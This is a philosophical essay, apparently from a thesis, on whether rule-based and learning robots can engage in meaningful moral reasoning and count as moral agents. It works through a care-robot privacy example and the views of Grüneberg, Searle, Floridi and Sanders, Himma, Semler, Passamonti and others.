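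Critics usually reply that the man is only part of a system that includes the book, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the book and still understand no Chinese. Another reply, which applies more directly to robots, is that cameras and motors connect a robot's symbols to the world, so its symbol for a resident responds to actual residents. According to Searle, the camera would only send the man more symbols. Philosophers still disagree about these replies. But even if a camera can connect a symbol with residents, it is less clear what would connect one with humiliation, which has no typical appearance.

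The Chinese room also casts doubt on testing for moral understanding by conversation. White, in *A General Theory of Moral Agency Grounding Computational Implementations*, discusses a test proposed by Moor. If a robot could justify its ethical decisions as persuasively as good human decision makers can, this would establish its competence in that area, in the way that evidence establishes any general claim. White notes that such tests share the difficulties Searle raised for conversational tests of intelligence. These difficulties don't refute Moor, because his test measures competence, but a robot could pass it without understanding the justifications it gives, just as the man in the room doesn't understand his answers.

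Searle's argument gives Grüneberg only limited support. Searle assumes that the man's answers are perfect, so the room would handle birthdays, funerals and condolence visits as well as any native speaker, whereas Grüneberg argues from a robot's failure to handle them. If Searle is right, the robot would lack understanding even if it handled every such occasion correctly.

Grüneberg relies more directly on Winograd, who wrote a well-known language program around 1970 and later became a critic of such systems. In one of Winograd's examples, a doctor asks a nurse whether a patient is eating. If the doctor is about to examine the patient, he wants to know whether she is in the middle of a meal. If she has anorexia, he wants to know whether she has eaten enough in the past day, and if she has just had surgery, whether she has taken any food by mouth. The nurse normally answers the right question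 without having to choose between these meanings. A medical program might have a single term, Eating(*x*), whose meaning a programmer has to decide before anyone asks the question.

Grüneberg calls such systems "blind" because of this dependence on the programmer. In the care home, somebody had to decide whether "she slept badly" counts as health information and whether a paramedic counts as a visitor. Unlike Searle's objection, this one gives reason to expect the robot to make mistakes in cases the programmer did not anticipate, as it does with the paramedic.

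The robot's problem cannot just be that it gets its meanings from people, since children learn the word "private" from people too. But a child who has learned it from closed bathroom doors will later apply it to diaries, and perhaps to her grandmother's illness. The better objection is that the robot cannot extend its terms in this way, and that objection would apply equally if the robot had invented the terms itself.

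Grüneberg also uses "blind" to mean that a robot is unaware of its own behaviour and cannot account for it. He mentions the objection that such a robot is not an agent, but decides that moral programming has to make do with blind agents. His reason for denying that these robots reason morally therefore can't be that they lack self-awareness.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) make two arguments against autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. One depends on the claim that no list of rules can capture moral judgement. In the other, they grant for the sake of argument that a machine might make the same decisions as a good human soldier, or better ones. They argue that it still could not make them for the right reasons, so its decisions would be morally deficient in at least one respect.

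Purves and his co-authors consider two accounts of what it is to act for a reason. On the first, a person acts because of a belief and a desire. For example, a nurse whispers because she wants to spare a resident embarrassment and believes that visitors can hear. On the second, she acts for a reason if she takes some fact, such as the visitors' presence, to count in favour of whispering. They think that a machine cannot act for a reason on either account, because it has no beliefs or desires and cannot take anything to be a reason.

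One example used to show why reasons matter is a racist who enlists in a just war so that he can kill members of an ethnic group he hates. He obeys the rules of war and kills only legitimate targets. Many people would still object to sending him, even though his conduct is no different from a decent soldier's.

The example supports the claim that reasons matter, but it also limits the objection. The racist can tell combatants from civilians and knows which killings the rules permit. He is certainly a moral agent, since people blame him for his motives, so someone can act for the wrong reasons and still be a moral agent. Purves and colleagues have to say that the machine is worse off than the racist because it acts for no reasons at all. That claim depends entirely on whether a machine can have beliefs and desires.

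Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, think that a machine might have them. The care robot has a stored goal of protecting residents' privacy and a stored description of who is listening. Together these produce a whisper, much as the nurse's desire and belief do. An opponent can reply that the robot doesn't care whether the resident is embarrassed. In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) find it plausible that robots will lack many of the mental capacities, such as empathy, that people need to make moral decisions. But other kinds of reasoners might not need those capacities, just as a calculator does long division without anything much like the working memory that people need for it.

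A related objection is about what the robot's verdicts mean. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* defines moral judgements as judgements about what is right or good in a sense that cannot be reduced to something else. When the care robot's software labels an action "permitted", it means only that the action matches nothing on a list of prohibitions. A nurse can say that it was right to answer the paramedic while knowing that the list prohibits it. On this definition, the robot's label is not a moral judgement, however often it agrees with hers. The definition does not rule out machines that make moral judgements, and the essay argues that machines that are both generally intelligent and good will have to make them.

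### Settling for less

Wallach and Allen distinguish operational morality, in which designers decide beforehand what the machine should do, from functional morality, in which the machine can do some moral reasoning or decision making itself. Allen says the distinction is not sharp. Operational morality generally suits machines with few options in fairly closed surroundings. In more open surroundings, where designers cannot foresee every situation, a machine needs functional morality, so it must be able to detect ethically relevant features and choose accordingly.

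They describe machines by their autonomy and their sensitivity to ethical considerations. An autopilot has a lot of autonomy and little ethical sensitivity, while a program that advises doctors on ethics may have the reverse. The care robot needs both, because it acts without supervision and what it says can harm people. Allen thought relatively little work had been done on giving machines both.

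He says he cares less about whether a machine "really" makes decisions than about whether it can weigh the factors that matter. Machines already approve credit card payments and help allocate hospital resources, and they can harm people whether or not they understand the results. He also points out that not all human kindness comes from explicit ethical reasoning. A man who catches a stranger's falling child probably hasn't reasoned from a principle. If people often act morally with so little reflection, a machine's lack of reflection is a weaker objection than it seems.

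Functional morality is the right standard for deciding whether to let a robot work in a care home. But it does not answer Grüneberg's question, which Allen leaves open. It also makes the frame problem more pressing, because a robot that cannot pick out what matters in a situation lacks the sensitivity that functional morality requires. Grüneberg could argue that a top-down robot falls short of even this modest standard outside closed surroundings.

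Winfield goes further on Robohub, claiming that his robot, which steps between people and manholes, reasons about ethics and is also an "ethical zombie". In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves like a person without having experiences, but Winfield uses the label because the robot can neither choose nor justify its behaviour. Full ethical agents can do both, and he thinks a huge gulf separates them from anything engineers are now building.

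The two halves of his claim are consistent if reasoning and justifying are separate abilities. A chess program can work out that a sacrifice wins in six moves, but it cannot explain why anyone would want to win. Similarly, Winfield's robot can work out that someone will fall if it stands still, but it cannot explain why falls are bad. Whether to call the first ability ethical reasoning is partly a choice of words, but it is a real ability, and a robot that merely conformed to the rule against letting people fall would not have it.

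### A clerk, a child and a robot

A good way to test these views is to compare the robot with people who follow the privacy rule with little understanding of it. A hospital records clerk releases a file if box 7 is signed. He has never wondered what the signature is for, and follows the procedure to keep his job. A six-year-old whose grandmother is ill has promised her not to tell anyone, and keeps the promise without knowing why it matters. The care robot refuses a visitor's request and prints how it derived the refusal, listing the question, the missing consent and the rule.

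| Requirement | Clerk | Child | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the words of the rule | Yes | Mostly | No, according to Searle |
| Can extend the rule's terms to new cases | Yes, but doesn't bother | Yes, with mistakes | Only as far as its designers foresaw |
| Acts for the right reasons | No | Yes, if she does it for her grandmother's sake | No, if it has no beliefs or desires |
| Detects what is ethically relevant | What is on the form | A little | What its designers listed |
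| Can justify the choice | By citing the procedure | By citing her promise | By citing the rule |

A clerk who refuses a request because the rules forbid it is hard to tell apart from a robot that does the same. Winograd compared rule-based programs to bureaucracies, where officials can disown a result by saying that they only followed the rules. People still consider the clerk a moral agent, because he is capable of moral reasoning even when he doesn't use it. If a man starts crying at the counter because he cannot find out what his wife died of, the clerk can put the form aside and think about what to do. The objection to the robot must therefore be that it lacks this capacity, and one thoughtless refusal is poor evidence of that.

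White similarly asks how anyone can say that Moor's lower categories contain no people before someone has described human moral agency in terms that also apply to machines. The clerk on an ordinary morning might belong in one of those categories.

The example of the child raises a problem for functional morality. The robot checks for consent every time, while the child may tell her teacher because she assumed that "anyone" did not include teachers. The robot therefore protects the grandmother's privacy better, which is a good reason to put it in charge of the records. But most people would still say that the child is closer to being moral, because she would be upset to learn that she had hurt her grandmother. The view that emphasises right reasons explains this reaction, which functional morality is not meant to explain.

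Allen counts it as a strength of top-down designs that their rules can explain a decision. The robot's printout lists the steps that actually produced its refusal, whereas the clerk, if challenged, might invent a concern for patients that he never had. But the printout doesn't justify the refusal, because it shows which rule the robot applied and not why the rule is a good one. The clerk and the child can't say much about that today either. The child will probably be able to in ten years, while the robot will print the same lines until somebody changes its software.

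### What "meaningful" could mean

These cases suggest that "meaningful moral reasoning" could mean reasoning that works reliably across contexts, reasoning that the system itself understands, or reasoning that leads it to act for moral reasons. Grüneberg uses "meaningful" in both of the first two senses. In his note on blind systems, he writes that a system whose programmer supplies the meanings produces no "meaningful behavior" of its own, which suggests understanding. Later he asks how a robot arm could make "meaningful use" of its skills, and there he seems to mean successful use, since the arm does this by learning to balance a pendulum.

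If he means reliability, the failure to grasp context in step 4 is directly relevant to the conclusion. A robot that reveals a diagnosis at teatime and withholds it from a paramedic does not apply its privacy rule reliably. But reliability is a matter of degree. The same robot might handle the rule well in a quiet office with one visitor at a time, and it would then be reasoning meaningfully there. To conclude that it doesn't reason morally at all, Grüneberg would need to say how reliable a reasoner has to be, and set the standard low enough that tactless adults still meet it.

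If Grüneberg means understanding, a failure to grasp context is only indirect evidence that it is missing. The traveller who cheered at a funeral understood grief, and the man in Searle's room gives perfect answers without understanding them. Grüneberg therefore needs a further premise linking understanding to a grasp of context. The most promising one is that someone who understands a moral term can apply it in a wide range of new situations once they know the relevant facts. Suppose a carer announced the insulin at teatime and was then told that the visitors could hear. If she still couldn't see what this had to do with privacy, people would doubt that she knew what privacy was. The traveller passes this test because she puts her phone away as soon as she learns that the procession is a funeral. A top-down robot often fails it, because learning that visitors are present doesn't change what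 it does unless its software already connects their presence with privacy.

This premise would give Grüneberg a fairly strong argument, but it would also imply that understanding comes in degrees and that a robot that applied its moral terms as flexibly as people do would understand them. Grüneberg could accept this, since he limits his claims to current and near-future technology, but Searle could not, because he thinks that no amount of ability produced by running a program would be enough for understanding.

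If "meaningful" refers to acting for moral reasons, failing to grasp context is even weaker evidence that a robot cannot do so. The child who tells her teacher has misjudged the situation, but until then she was keeping quiet for her grandmother's sake. The racist soldier acts out of hatred even though he judges every situation correctly. Grüneberg would need the premise that no state of a robot's software could amount to caring about someone or taking a fact as a reason. Purves and colleagues defend a premise of this kind. But if it is true, even a robot that knew every custom and never misread an occasion would fail to reason morally, so the argument would not need frame problems or funerals.

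## Moral agency on accounts that look only at the individual

Suppose Grüneberg has shown that a top-down robot does no meaningful moral reasoning, in whichever sense of "meaningful" suits him best. To conclude that the robot is not a moral agent, he also needs a claim about what moral agents must be like. He looks for that claim in individualistic accounts, but philosophers who hold such accounts disagree about which properties matter, and some do not require moral reasoning at all.

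### From a property to a status

In the pattern of inference that Grüneberg takes from Coeckelbergh, an entity *e* has a property *p*, anything with *p* has a moral status *s*, and so *e* has *s*. For example, someone might argue that a dog deserves protection from cruelty because it can feel pain and anything that can feel pain deserves that protection. The inference is valid whatever *p* and *s* stand for, so a critic has to reject a premise. The pattern is individualistic because a person could check the first premise by examining *e* alone, without asking who made it, who uses it or what the people around it think of it.

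To deny that a robot is a moral agent, Grüneberg has to treat moral reasoning as necessary for moral agency. He does not have to treat it as sufficient, so he can agree with Brey (2014) that some future robots may be capable of moral deliberation but will probably still lack features that full-blown moral agents need.

Grüneberg mentions other properties that could take the place of *p*, such as acting for reasons, understanding and consciousness, but does not examine them. His conclusion about individualistic accounts in general therefore relies on the properties he chose to examine, and a philosopher who would choose others need not accept it.

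### Autonomy, moral reasoning and responsiveness

Grüneberg's minimal test of autonomy comes from Gunderson and Gunderson, who wrote it for artificial agents. A care robot can pass this test when its patient has refused a heart tablet. Its software generates three options, which are to repeat the reminder, accept the refusal or call a nurse. It then selects one using the designers' principle and sends the commands to the motors, and nobody overrides it.

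The condition that no other agent overrides the choice can be read in two ways. If it requires only that nobody in fact intervenes, the robot is autonomous until a nurse presses the stop button. If it requires that nobody *could* intervene, no robot with a stop button is autonomous, but neither is a student nurse whose supervisor can take over at any moment. Grüneberg probably means the first, since he counts drones that control their own flight route as autonomous, and someone on the ground can usually take control of a drone.

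On either reading, the test does not depend on where the robot's standards come from. Many philosophers use "autonomy" to mean governing oneself by standards that are in some sense one's own. In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) argues that designed systems generally lack the autonomy that responsibility requires. The care robot could pass Gunderson and Gunderson's test and fail Gudmunsen's, so two philosophers who both require autonomy can reach opposite conclusions about the same machine.

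Grüneberg includes virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express, among the theories on which an agent could base its moral reasoning. He describes it as the theory on which the goodness of an action depends on its context, but leaves it out of his discussion of robots because he thinks it requires some self-awareness. The omission is awkward because the premise he most needs to support is that moral reasoning requires a grasp of context, and virtue ethics would best explain why it does.

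Responsiveness is the most demanding of the three. The agent must understand its conduct, even if only afterwards, and must also understand that people will judge the consequences in a cultural and legal context that restricts what individuals may do and may lead to sanctions. A nurse who has let slip a resident's diagnosis has this capacity if she can look back and see that the visitors now know, that the resident is embarrassed, and that the care home may discipline her. Other philosophers use "responsiveness to moral reasons" for a different capacity, the ability to recognise moral considerations and act on them. The nurse failed to respond to a moral reason at the time, but she is responsive in Grüneberg's sense if she understands her mistake later.

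### Two routes to the same denial

Grüneberg gives two arguments that a top-down robot is not a moral agent. The first is that the robot fails to grasp cultural context, which is supposed to rule out meaningful moral reasoning. The second is that a moral agent must be responsive, responsiveness requires self-awareness, and no current robot is self-aware, so no current robot is a moral agent.

If the premises about responsiveness are true, they establish the conclusion about agency without the argument from context. Similarly, failing the eye test is enough to deny an applicant a pilot's licence, however well or badly she flies. Even so, Grüneberg has reasons to want the argument from context as further support.

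For one thing, Grüneberg hardly argues that robots lack responsiveness. He says that the necessary self-awareness is out of technical reach, then asks whether robots without it could reason morally. How far a robot falls short also depends on how strictly one reads the requirement. DIARC can already state which prohibition made it reject a command. A designer could extend this so that a care robot reported every evening what it had said, who had heard it and which rules it had broken. This would be a kind of reflection on its conduct, though probably not the understanding Grüneberg means. Anyone who thought it was enough would reject the argument from responsiveness, and Grüneberg would then need the argument from context.

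A reader might also be unsure about both arguments. Suppose she thinks the argument from responsiveness has an 80% chance of being sound and the argument from context a 60% chance. If these chances were independent, the chance that at least one argument was sound would be 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 92%. The actual chance would be lower because both arguments assume that a moral agent must have every property on Grüneberg's list, and both may fail if that assumption is wrong.

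The routes also apply to different machines. Any robot without self-awareness lacks responsiveness, whatever its architecture, so the route through responsiveness is not specific to top-down designs. Only the route through context depends on how the robot's software works.

But they are not completely separate, because Grüneberg's definition of responsiveness already involves culture. A robot that cannot tell that a reminder became a disclosure because visitors were present cannot understand what it did or why the family is complaining. Grüneberg could therefore argue directly from the robot's failure to grasp context to its lack of responsiveness. This would be better in one respect than his actual argument, because it would not depend on the undefined word "meaningful".

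### Accounts that do not require a mind

Both routes rely on Grüneberg's list, so we can test his conclusion by judging the same robot by other philosophers' lists. Our example is the care robot with the privacy rule, which told a resident at teatime, in front of three visitors, to take her insulin. We assume that its designers fixed its rules before delivery. Behdadi and Munthe describe the debate about artificial moral agents as divided between "standard" and "functionalist" conceptions. Roughly, standard conceptions require a mind, while functionalist ones only require that the machine works in the right way.

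Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, defend an account that requires no free will, mental states or responsibility. Instead, an agent must have three features:

- It is interactive, meaning that it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- It is autonomous, meaning that it can change its state without a stimulus.
- It is adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

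Whether something has these features depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of observable features someone chooses to describe. Floridi and Sanders accept that animals and organisations can be moral agents too.

The care robot is interactive, since it responds to a visitor's question by refusing to answer, and autonomous, since its clock can prompt a reminder that nobody asked for. Whether it is adaptable depends on who is describing it. If it uses the Andersons' principle, it might accept a patient's refusal at nine and challenge the same refusal at noon. To a nurse, its rules seem to have changed, but its designer knows that it has applied one fixed principle to a new score.

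*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* bases an objection on this difference. It distinguishes the user's view from the designer's view and considers an agent that runs on a table it cannot modify. According to the objection, anyone who takes the designer's view will see that this agent is not a moral agent and that its designer is wholly responsible for what it does. Many top-down robots would fit this description.

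If the robot qualifies, Floridi and Sanders judge its morality by a threshold on its observable features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it. Suppose the feature is the number of people who learn a diagnosis without the resident's consent, and the threshold is zero. Three people learn the diagnosis from the teatime reminder, so the robot is an evil agent. Its failure to grasp the context makes it a bad moral agent but doesn't disqualify it from being one.

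This account arguably makes moral agency too easy to achieve. A spam filter that updates its own rules and deletes one important letter could count as an evil agent. *Levels of abstraction and morality* criticises the whole attempt to turn systems into moral agents through thresholds and state changes. Floridi and Sanders acknowledge that extending the class of moral agents to artificial ones is the main drawback of their approach, but they think it is worth accepting because it lets people discuss the morality of a machine's actions without first settling whether the machine has a mind.

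Misselhorn requires more than changes of state for moral agency. She thinks machines can have states that produce actions as a person's beliefs and desires do, although these states involve no consciousness and the people who program and use the machine give them their content. She calls them quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, borrowing the prefix from Kendall Walton, who says readers weeping for a fictional character have quasi-emotions. The care robot's record of who is in the room and its stored goal of protecting privacy are plausible examples.

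According to Misselhorn, a machine can be a functional moral agent if it acts on such states and can identify morally relevant information. It is not responsible for what it does, because responsibility requires free will and genuine intentionality. Functional agency also comes in degrees, and she notes that machines' moral reasoning is so far restricted to narrow domains. On this account, the teatime mistake is evidence that the robot's agency extends to fewer situations than its designers hoped. The robot might still be a functional moral agent when a single visitor asks it a direct question.

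### Accounts that do require a mind

Himma's *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* starts from the idea that moral agents are accountable for what they do. They must know right from wrong and be able to choose their acts freely. To know right from wrong, an agent has to understand moral concepts, grasp basic moral principles, identify the facts that make one rule relevant and another irrelevant, and apply the rules correctly to clear cases. Himma thinks it reasonable to suppose that all this requires consciousness, since praise and censure make sense only for beings that can feel emotions such as pride and shame.

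Himma's requirement about relevant facts is close to Grüneberg's own position, and the care robot seems to fail it at teatime, when it does not see that the visitors' presence makes the privacy rule relevant. But Himma's examples are much easier. The agent has to see that a rule against causing harm applies to pointing a loaded gun at someone's head and pulling the trigger, or that the rule against murder prohibits setting fire to a person. A robot might recognise both and still misjudge every visit like this one. On Himma's account, then, ordinary tactlessness does not disqualify a robot any more than it disqualifies a person. The robot is not a moral agent because it is not conscious, and judging every occasion correctly would bring it no closer to being one.

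The philosopher Deborah Johnson reaches a similar conclusion based on intentions. In *Computer systems* (2006), she argues that the behaviour of computers meets four of the five conditions in the traditional account of moral agency, but cannot meet the most important one because computers do not have mental states. Even if people called some of their internal states mental, these would not be intendings to act, which arise from an agent's freedom. By this standard, the care robot is not a moral agent, whether it announces the insulin or whispers.

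Other philosophers drop the requirement of consciousness but keep some of the others. Gudmunsen requires a moral agent to have intentional states, respond adequately to moral reasons, and be autonomous. On this view, an artificial system could in principle respond to moral reasons, but many would do so only by deferring to somebody else's moral judgement, and so would not be responsible. The care robot defers completely, because its designers decided what privacy requires and it applies their decision. If they corrected the rule so that the robot whispered in front of visitors, it would respond to one more moral reason without becoming any more autonomous.

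Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, distinguishes deontic moral agents, whose actions can be morally wrong, from responsible moral agents, who can also bear responsibility for them. A toddler who bites his sister might be a deontic agent without being a responsible one. Semler argues that moral agency requires the capacity for intentional action but not consciousness, and that existing AI systems lack this capacity because they have no mental states. According to Semler, they also lack moral understanding and responsiveness to moral reasons.

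Semler's verdict is about large language models and systems that learn from rewards, so applying it to a top-down robot takes some extrapolation. Such a robot stores explicit descriptions of visitors and goals, so someone who thinks mental states are representations might be more willing to say it has them. The case for its moral understanding would still be weak. If it announces a diagnosis only because no rule connects visitors with privacy, that is good evidence that it doesn't understand what privacy is for. Missing the context therefore counts against the robot on Semler's account, though it may already fail for lack of mental states.

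The table records how each account judges the care robot.

| Account | Is the robot a moral agent? | Does missing the context count against its agency? |
|---|---|---|
| Grüneberg's list | No | Yes, through moral reasoning |
| Floridi and Sanders | It depends on the level of abstraction | No, it only makes the robot a bad agent |
| Misselhorn | Yes, in a functional sense | It narrows the robot's domain |
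| Himma | No, because it is not conscious | Only if the robot also misses clear cases |
| Johnson | No, because it has no intendings to act | No |
| Gudmunsen | Probably not, because it defers to its designers | Somewhat, since it responds to fewer moral reasons |
| Semler | Probably not | Yes, as evidence that it lacks moral understanding |

Most of these philosophers would deny that the robot is a moral agent, but usually for reasons that have little to do with tea parties or funerals. The claim that all individualistic accounts must deny agency to top-down robots is also too broad. When Grüneberg introduces accounts that ascribe agency based on an agent's properties, he cites Floridi and Sanders and a paper by Misselhorn. Of the accounts in the table, theirs give the robot the best claim to agency. He says that the relevant properties come from the concept of a person, which fits Himma's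 and Johnson's lists but not interactivity or adaptability.

If Grüneberg restricted his conclusion to accounts modelled on persons, it would be nearly right. But culture would matter little to it, because a robot without consciousness or intentions fails these accounts even if it understands every custom. A failure to grasp context rules out agency by itself only if an account requires moral reasoning that works in ordinary social life, a standard well above recognising murder. Someone could defend such an account, and many people would find it attractive, but Grüneberg needs to argue for it because he cannot assume that individualistic philosophers already accept it.

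### Criteria that ignore culture

Grüneberg complains that standard ethics relies on "culturally independent" criteria, which isolate the agent from its surroundings. He then argues that robots fail one of these criteria because they do not grasp cultural contexts. This looks inconsistent, because a criterion that requires an agent to grasp cultural contexts is not culturally independent.

The two claims are compatible if meeting a general criterion can require local knowledge. For example, a linguist can define the capacity for language for all speakers without mentioning Japanese or German, but a person can exercise that capacity only by speaking a particular language, which requires knowing what its phrases mean to the people who use them. Similarly, a philosopher can require moral reasoning without mentioning any culture, but a carer can exercise it only if she knows what the people she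 looks after consider insulting or private.

Himma suggests that every culture may accept the principle that it is wrong to harm people intentionally unless they have done something to warrant it. His requirements mean that an agent in any culture must be able to tell when this principle is relevant. But to recognise that a remark will humiliate someone, and so harm her, a person needs to know how people in that place talk to each other. Grüneberg's definition of responsiveness also requires an understanding of cultural contexts without specifying a culture.

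However, this solution makes the rest of Grüneberg's argument harder to make. The traveller who cheered at a foreign funeral still had the capacity for moral reasoning, just as someone who speaks no Japanese still has the capacity for language. Semler asks separately whether consciousness is necessary for *possessing* moral agency and for *exercising* it, and Grüneberg needs the same distinction. A nurse who has just moved abroad may exercise her capacity for moral reasoning badly for a few months, but she still possesses it. To show that the robot does not possess this capacity, Grüneberg has to show that the robot lacks local understanding everywhere, including in the care home its designers had in mind.

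Grüneberg could argue for this by comparing the robot to a tourist with a phrasebook. She can order tea and ask the way to the station in perfect Japanese, but she is lost when the waiter asks her something not in the book, and nobody would say she speaks the language. A top-down robot with a hundred well-chosen norms may handle a hundred situations correctly in much the same way. The comparison supports his view, but it also makes the boundary look vague. A tourist who learns more phrases and starts to combine them will eventually speak some Japanese, but no particular phrase marks the point at which she begins to.

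If general criteria can require local understanding, Grüneberg also has less reason to abandon individualistic accounts. The nurse learned the customs of her care home from other people, but she now has this knowledge herself, so an individualistic account can include it among her properties. He also complains that these accounts deny agency to robots and therefore cannot explain why robots matter ethically. This complaint assumes that a thing gets its ethical importance from being a moral agent. Johnson denies that computers are moral agents, but she says that people cannot dismiss them from the realm of morality as they would dismiss natural objects, because computers have intentionality. Brey calls the parts of a social network that have moral implications "moral factors", as an alternative to treating artefacts as agents. Either could say that the announcement at teatime mattered morally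 because it harmed the resident, without saying that the robot did wrong.

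## Whether learning systems escape the argument

The care robot announced a resident's insulin in front of visitors because no rule in its software connected visitors with privacy. Its designers could train it on recordings of tactful carers instead of writing rules. A robot that learned its conduct this way might escape Grüneberg's argument if the problem is that everything was written down beforehand, but not if the problem is that the robot is a machine. Grüneberg believes that the frame problem arises in bottom-up designs too.

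### Networks, bodies and the frame problem

Misselhorn was more hopeful. Her chapter *Robots as moral agents?* (2013), as Grüneberg reports, pointed to connectionist and embodied systems as a way to overcome the frame problem. A connectionist system is a neural network, which stores what it has learned in the strengths of the connections between simple units. An embodied system gets much of its guidance from continuous contact between its body and its surroundings, so it needs less of a world model.

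A network has a clear advantage in telling a birthday party from a funeral. A programmer who gives each of 20 features its own weight can't express that the meaning of laughter depends on whether it occurs alongside the past tense. Covering every pair of features would take another 190 weights, and every group of three another 1,140. A network can learn from examples which combinations matter, including some its designers never thought of.

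Embodiment helps in a different way. A household robot that matches its volume to the voices around it will speak softly among whispering mourners and more loudly once old friends start telling stories about the dead man. A tactful guest does roughly the same, and the robot needs no representation of death to do it. But matching volume doesn't control what the robot says, so it could still congratulate the widow.

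Philosophers who write about robots of this kind distinguish acting well in a familiar context from adapting to a new one, when nobody can say how many contexts there might be. Learned habits and bodily responses work well in familiar contexts, but adapting to new ones is harder. For example, a network trained on thousands of birthdays and funerals may still do badly at a birthday party for a woman who died a month ago.

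Grüneberg rejects Misselhorn's optimism for a different reason. Citing his own earlier work, he says that such systems are "not even able to distinguish between themselves and the world", and adds that even Dreyfus, whom he describes as a proponent of embodied architectures, admits this. He doesn't explain why this inability would keep a system from finding what is relevant.

There could be a practical connection. Suppose a robot comes into a room playing music and the guests fall silent. If it can't tell a silence it caused from one that was already there, it will misinterpret the silence and learn nothing from the mistake. That makes the claim one about engineering, and it is probably false in general, because software can keep a copy of each motor command, predict what the sensors should register as a result, and attribute any other change to the world. This lets a robot tell whether the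 picture shifted because its camera turned or because somebody moved the furniture.

His own research also counts against the practical reading. In *A lesson from subjective computing*, Grüneberg and Suzuki attribute an "autonomous self-relation" to a learning robot that works out which of its earlier movements a trainer was reacting to. They say the robot is not a full-blown subject and distinguish this kind of subjectivity from consciousness. Still, a system that separates its own movements from a trainer's signals distinguishes itself from the world to some degree.

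Perhaps he means that these systems have no concept of themselves. That is more plausible, but it has little to do with relevance. A dog may have no concept of itself, yet it can notice that its owner is crying and leave the ball alone. If moral agency requires a concept of oneself, the reason is more likely to be responsiveness, which Grüneberg denies to all current robots, whatever their architecture.

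He could make a better case by pointing out that the designers of learning systems still choose the sensors, the training examples and the measure of success. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, this measure is a reward function that scores the system's actions. Grüneberg and Suzuki note that engineers must design this function carefully, or the system may spend a long time searching at random for its first reward.

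A care robot that gets a point for every tablet a resident swallows may learn that residents give in after the sixth reminder, and nothing in its training will penalize it for pestering them. Its designers didn't have to list the features of a refusal, but they still left out the residents' autonomy, just as the designers of a rule-based robot would if they forgot to write a rule about it.

The frame problem therefore recurs in learning systems, though in a milder form. Unlike a top-down robot, a learning robot can respond to a feature that its designers omitted, as long as its sensors register the feature and the examples or rewards it learns from favor using it.

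Misselhorn herself has since become wary of purely bottom-up designs, for practical reasons. It is hard to tell when such a system has acquired a capacity for moral learning, to predict how it will develop, and to reconstruct how it reached a decision. She would confine these designs to controlled laboratory conditions. These difficulties don't show that a learning system can't be a moral agent, though one recent argument for that conclusion is based on unpredictability.

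### The argument from the halting problem

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) argues that a machine that infers its moral principles from data cannot be a moral agent, whatever learning method it uses. His target is the bottom-up form of what Moor calls an explicit ethical agent. Despite the title, he leaves open how far the argument applies to top-down machines.

The argument relies on a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936. It states that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Suppose such a checker existed. Somebody could then write a program called Contrary that runs the checker on Contrary's own code and does the opposite of what it predicts, looping forever if the prediction is that Contrary will finish and stopping if the prediction is that it will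 run forever. The checker would be wrong about Contrary either way, so no such checker can exist.

Passamonti puts moral problems into a standard form: does action *x* have moral property *P*, and is *x* consistent with all the agent's prior moral commitments? He takes the second question from the psychologists Paxton and Greene, who define moral reasoning as consciously checking a judgement for consistency with one's other commitments.

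He then imagines a military drone that has learned three commitments: to destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. It has locked on to an airbase when a group of civilians gathers beside the aircraft. The drone will strike or abort if its software finishes reconsidering, but if the computation never finishes, it stays on course and hits the target without having decided to.

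To rule this out, somebody would need what Passamonti calls a Moral Checking Machine, which would determine in advance whether the drone's software will reach a decision. He argues that, by Turing's theorem, no machine could do this with certainty. He thinks a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances and in the time available, so he concludes that the drone isn't one.

Turing's theorem does not support this conclusion. It rules out a method that can determine, for every program, whether that program will finish. The drone's engineers only need to check the drone's program, and they can often prove that a particular program finishes. This is especially easy for a standard neural network, one of the easiest cases, because it performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications for each output. Passamonti emphasises that nobody can read the moral knowledge such a system has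 learned. That makes the network's decision hard to predict, but engineers can still tell that it will produce one.

Other software may involve an open-ended search, but its designers can add a time limit, so that the drone aborts if it has no answer after two seconds. In the thought experiment, failing to decide leads to a strike only because somebody made striking the default. A human operator ordered to hold fire when in doubt follows much the same policy as a drone with a time limit, and we don't normally think this stops her from being a moral agent. This comparison offers a reply to the objection that an abort forced by a time limit is not a moral decision.

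People don't meet this standard either. They sometimes freeze, or hesitate until it is too late, although Passamonti says that a human operator in this position would always decide on an action, even if only to carry on. Requiring a moral agent to be certain to decide every time would therefore mean that there are no moral agents.

If the halting problem did threaten moral machines, it would probably threaten top-down ones more than learning ones. A program that looks for a proof that an action is permitted may search forever if no proof exists and the logic is expressive enough, while a fixed-size network can't get stuck this way. Passamonti suggests, however, that the explicit rules of top-down machines might make them more predictable.

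A more realistic worry is that a machine will finish too late. Passamonti cites Stenseke, who argues that moral problems are mathematically intractable because ethical choices can be combined in so many ways. The utilitarian robot had a similar problem, since its search was finite but could take longer than the age of the universe. Pruning and sampling help with both. Neither problem is about relevance. The drone has already registered that civilians are present and that their presence is a reason to reconsider, which Grüneberg thinks machines can't do.

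### Learning reasons from feedback

Designers can also combine learning with stated reasons, so that people can still read what the system has learned. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) develops such a design and tests it in a simulated world with a river and a narrow bridge. A robot must carry a package from the north shore to the south. People wander around and sometimes fall into the water, where they soon drown unless the robot rescues them. If the robot bumps into someone on the bridge, it might push them into the water.

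Through reinforcement learning, the robot acquires a policy for delivering the package, which is a mapping from situations to actions. An ethics module can then override or restrict this policy, in the following steps:

1. The module determines which morally relevant facts hold, such as that somebody is in the water or that somebody is on the bridge.
2. It applies default rules, each of which links a fact to an obligation. Somebody's being in the water is a reason to rescue them, and somebody's being on the bridge is a reason not to push them off.
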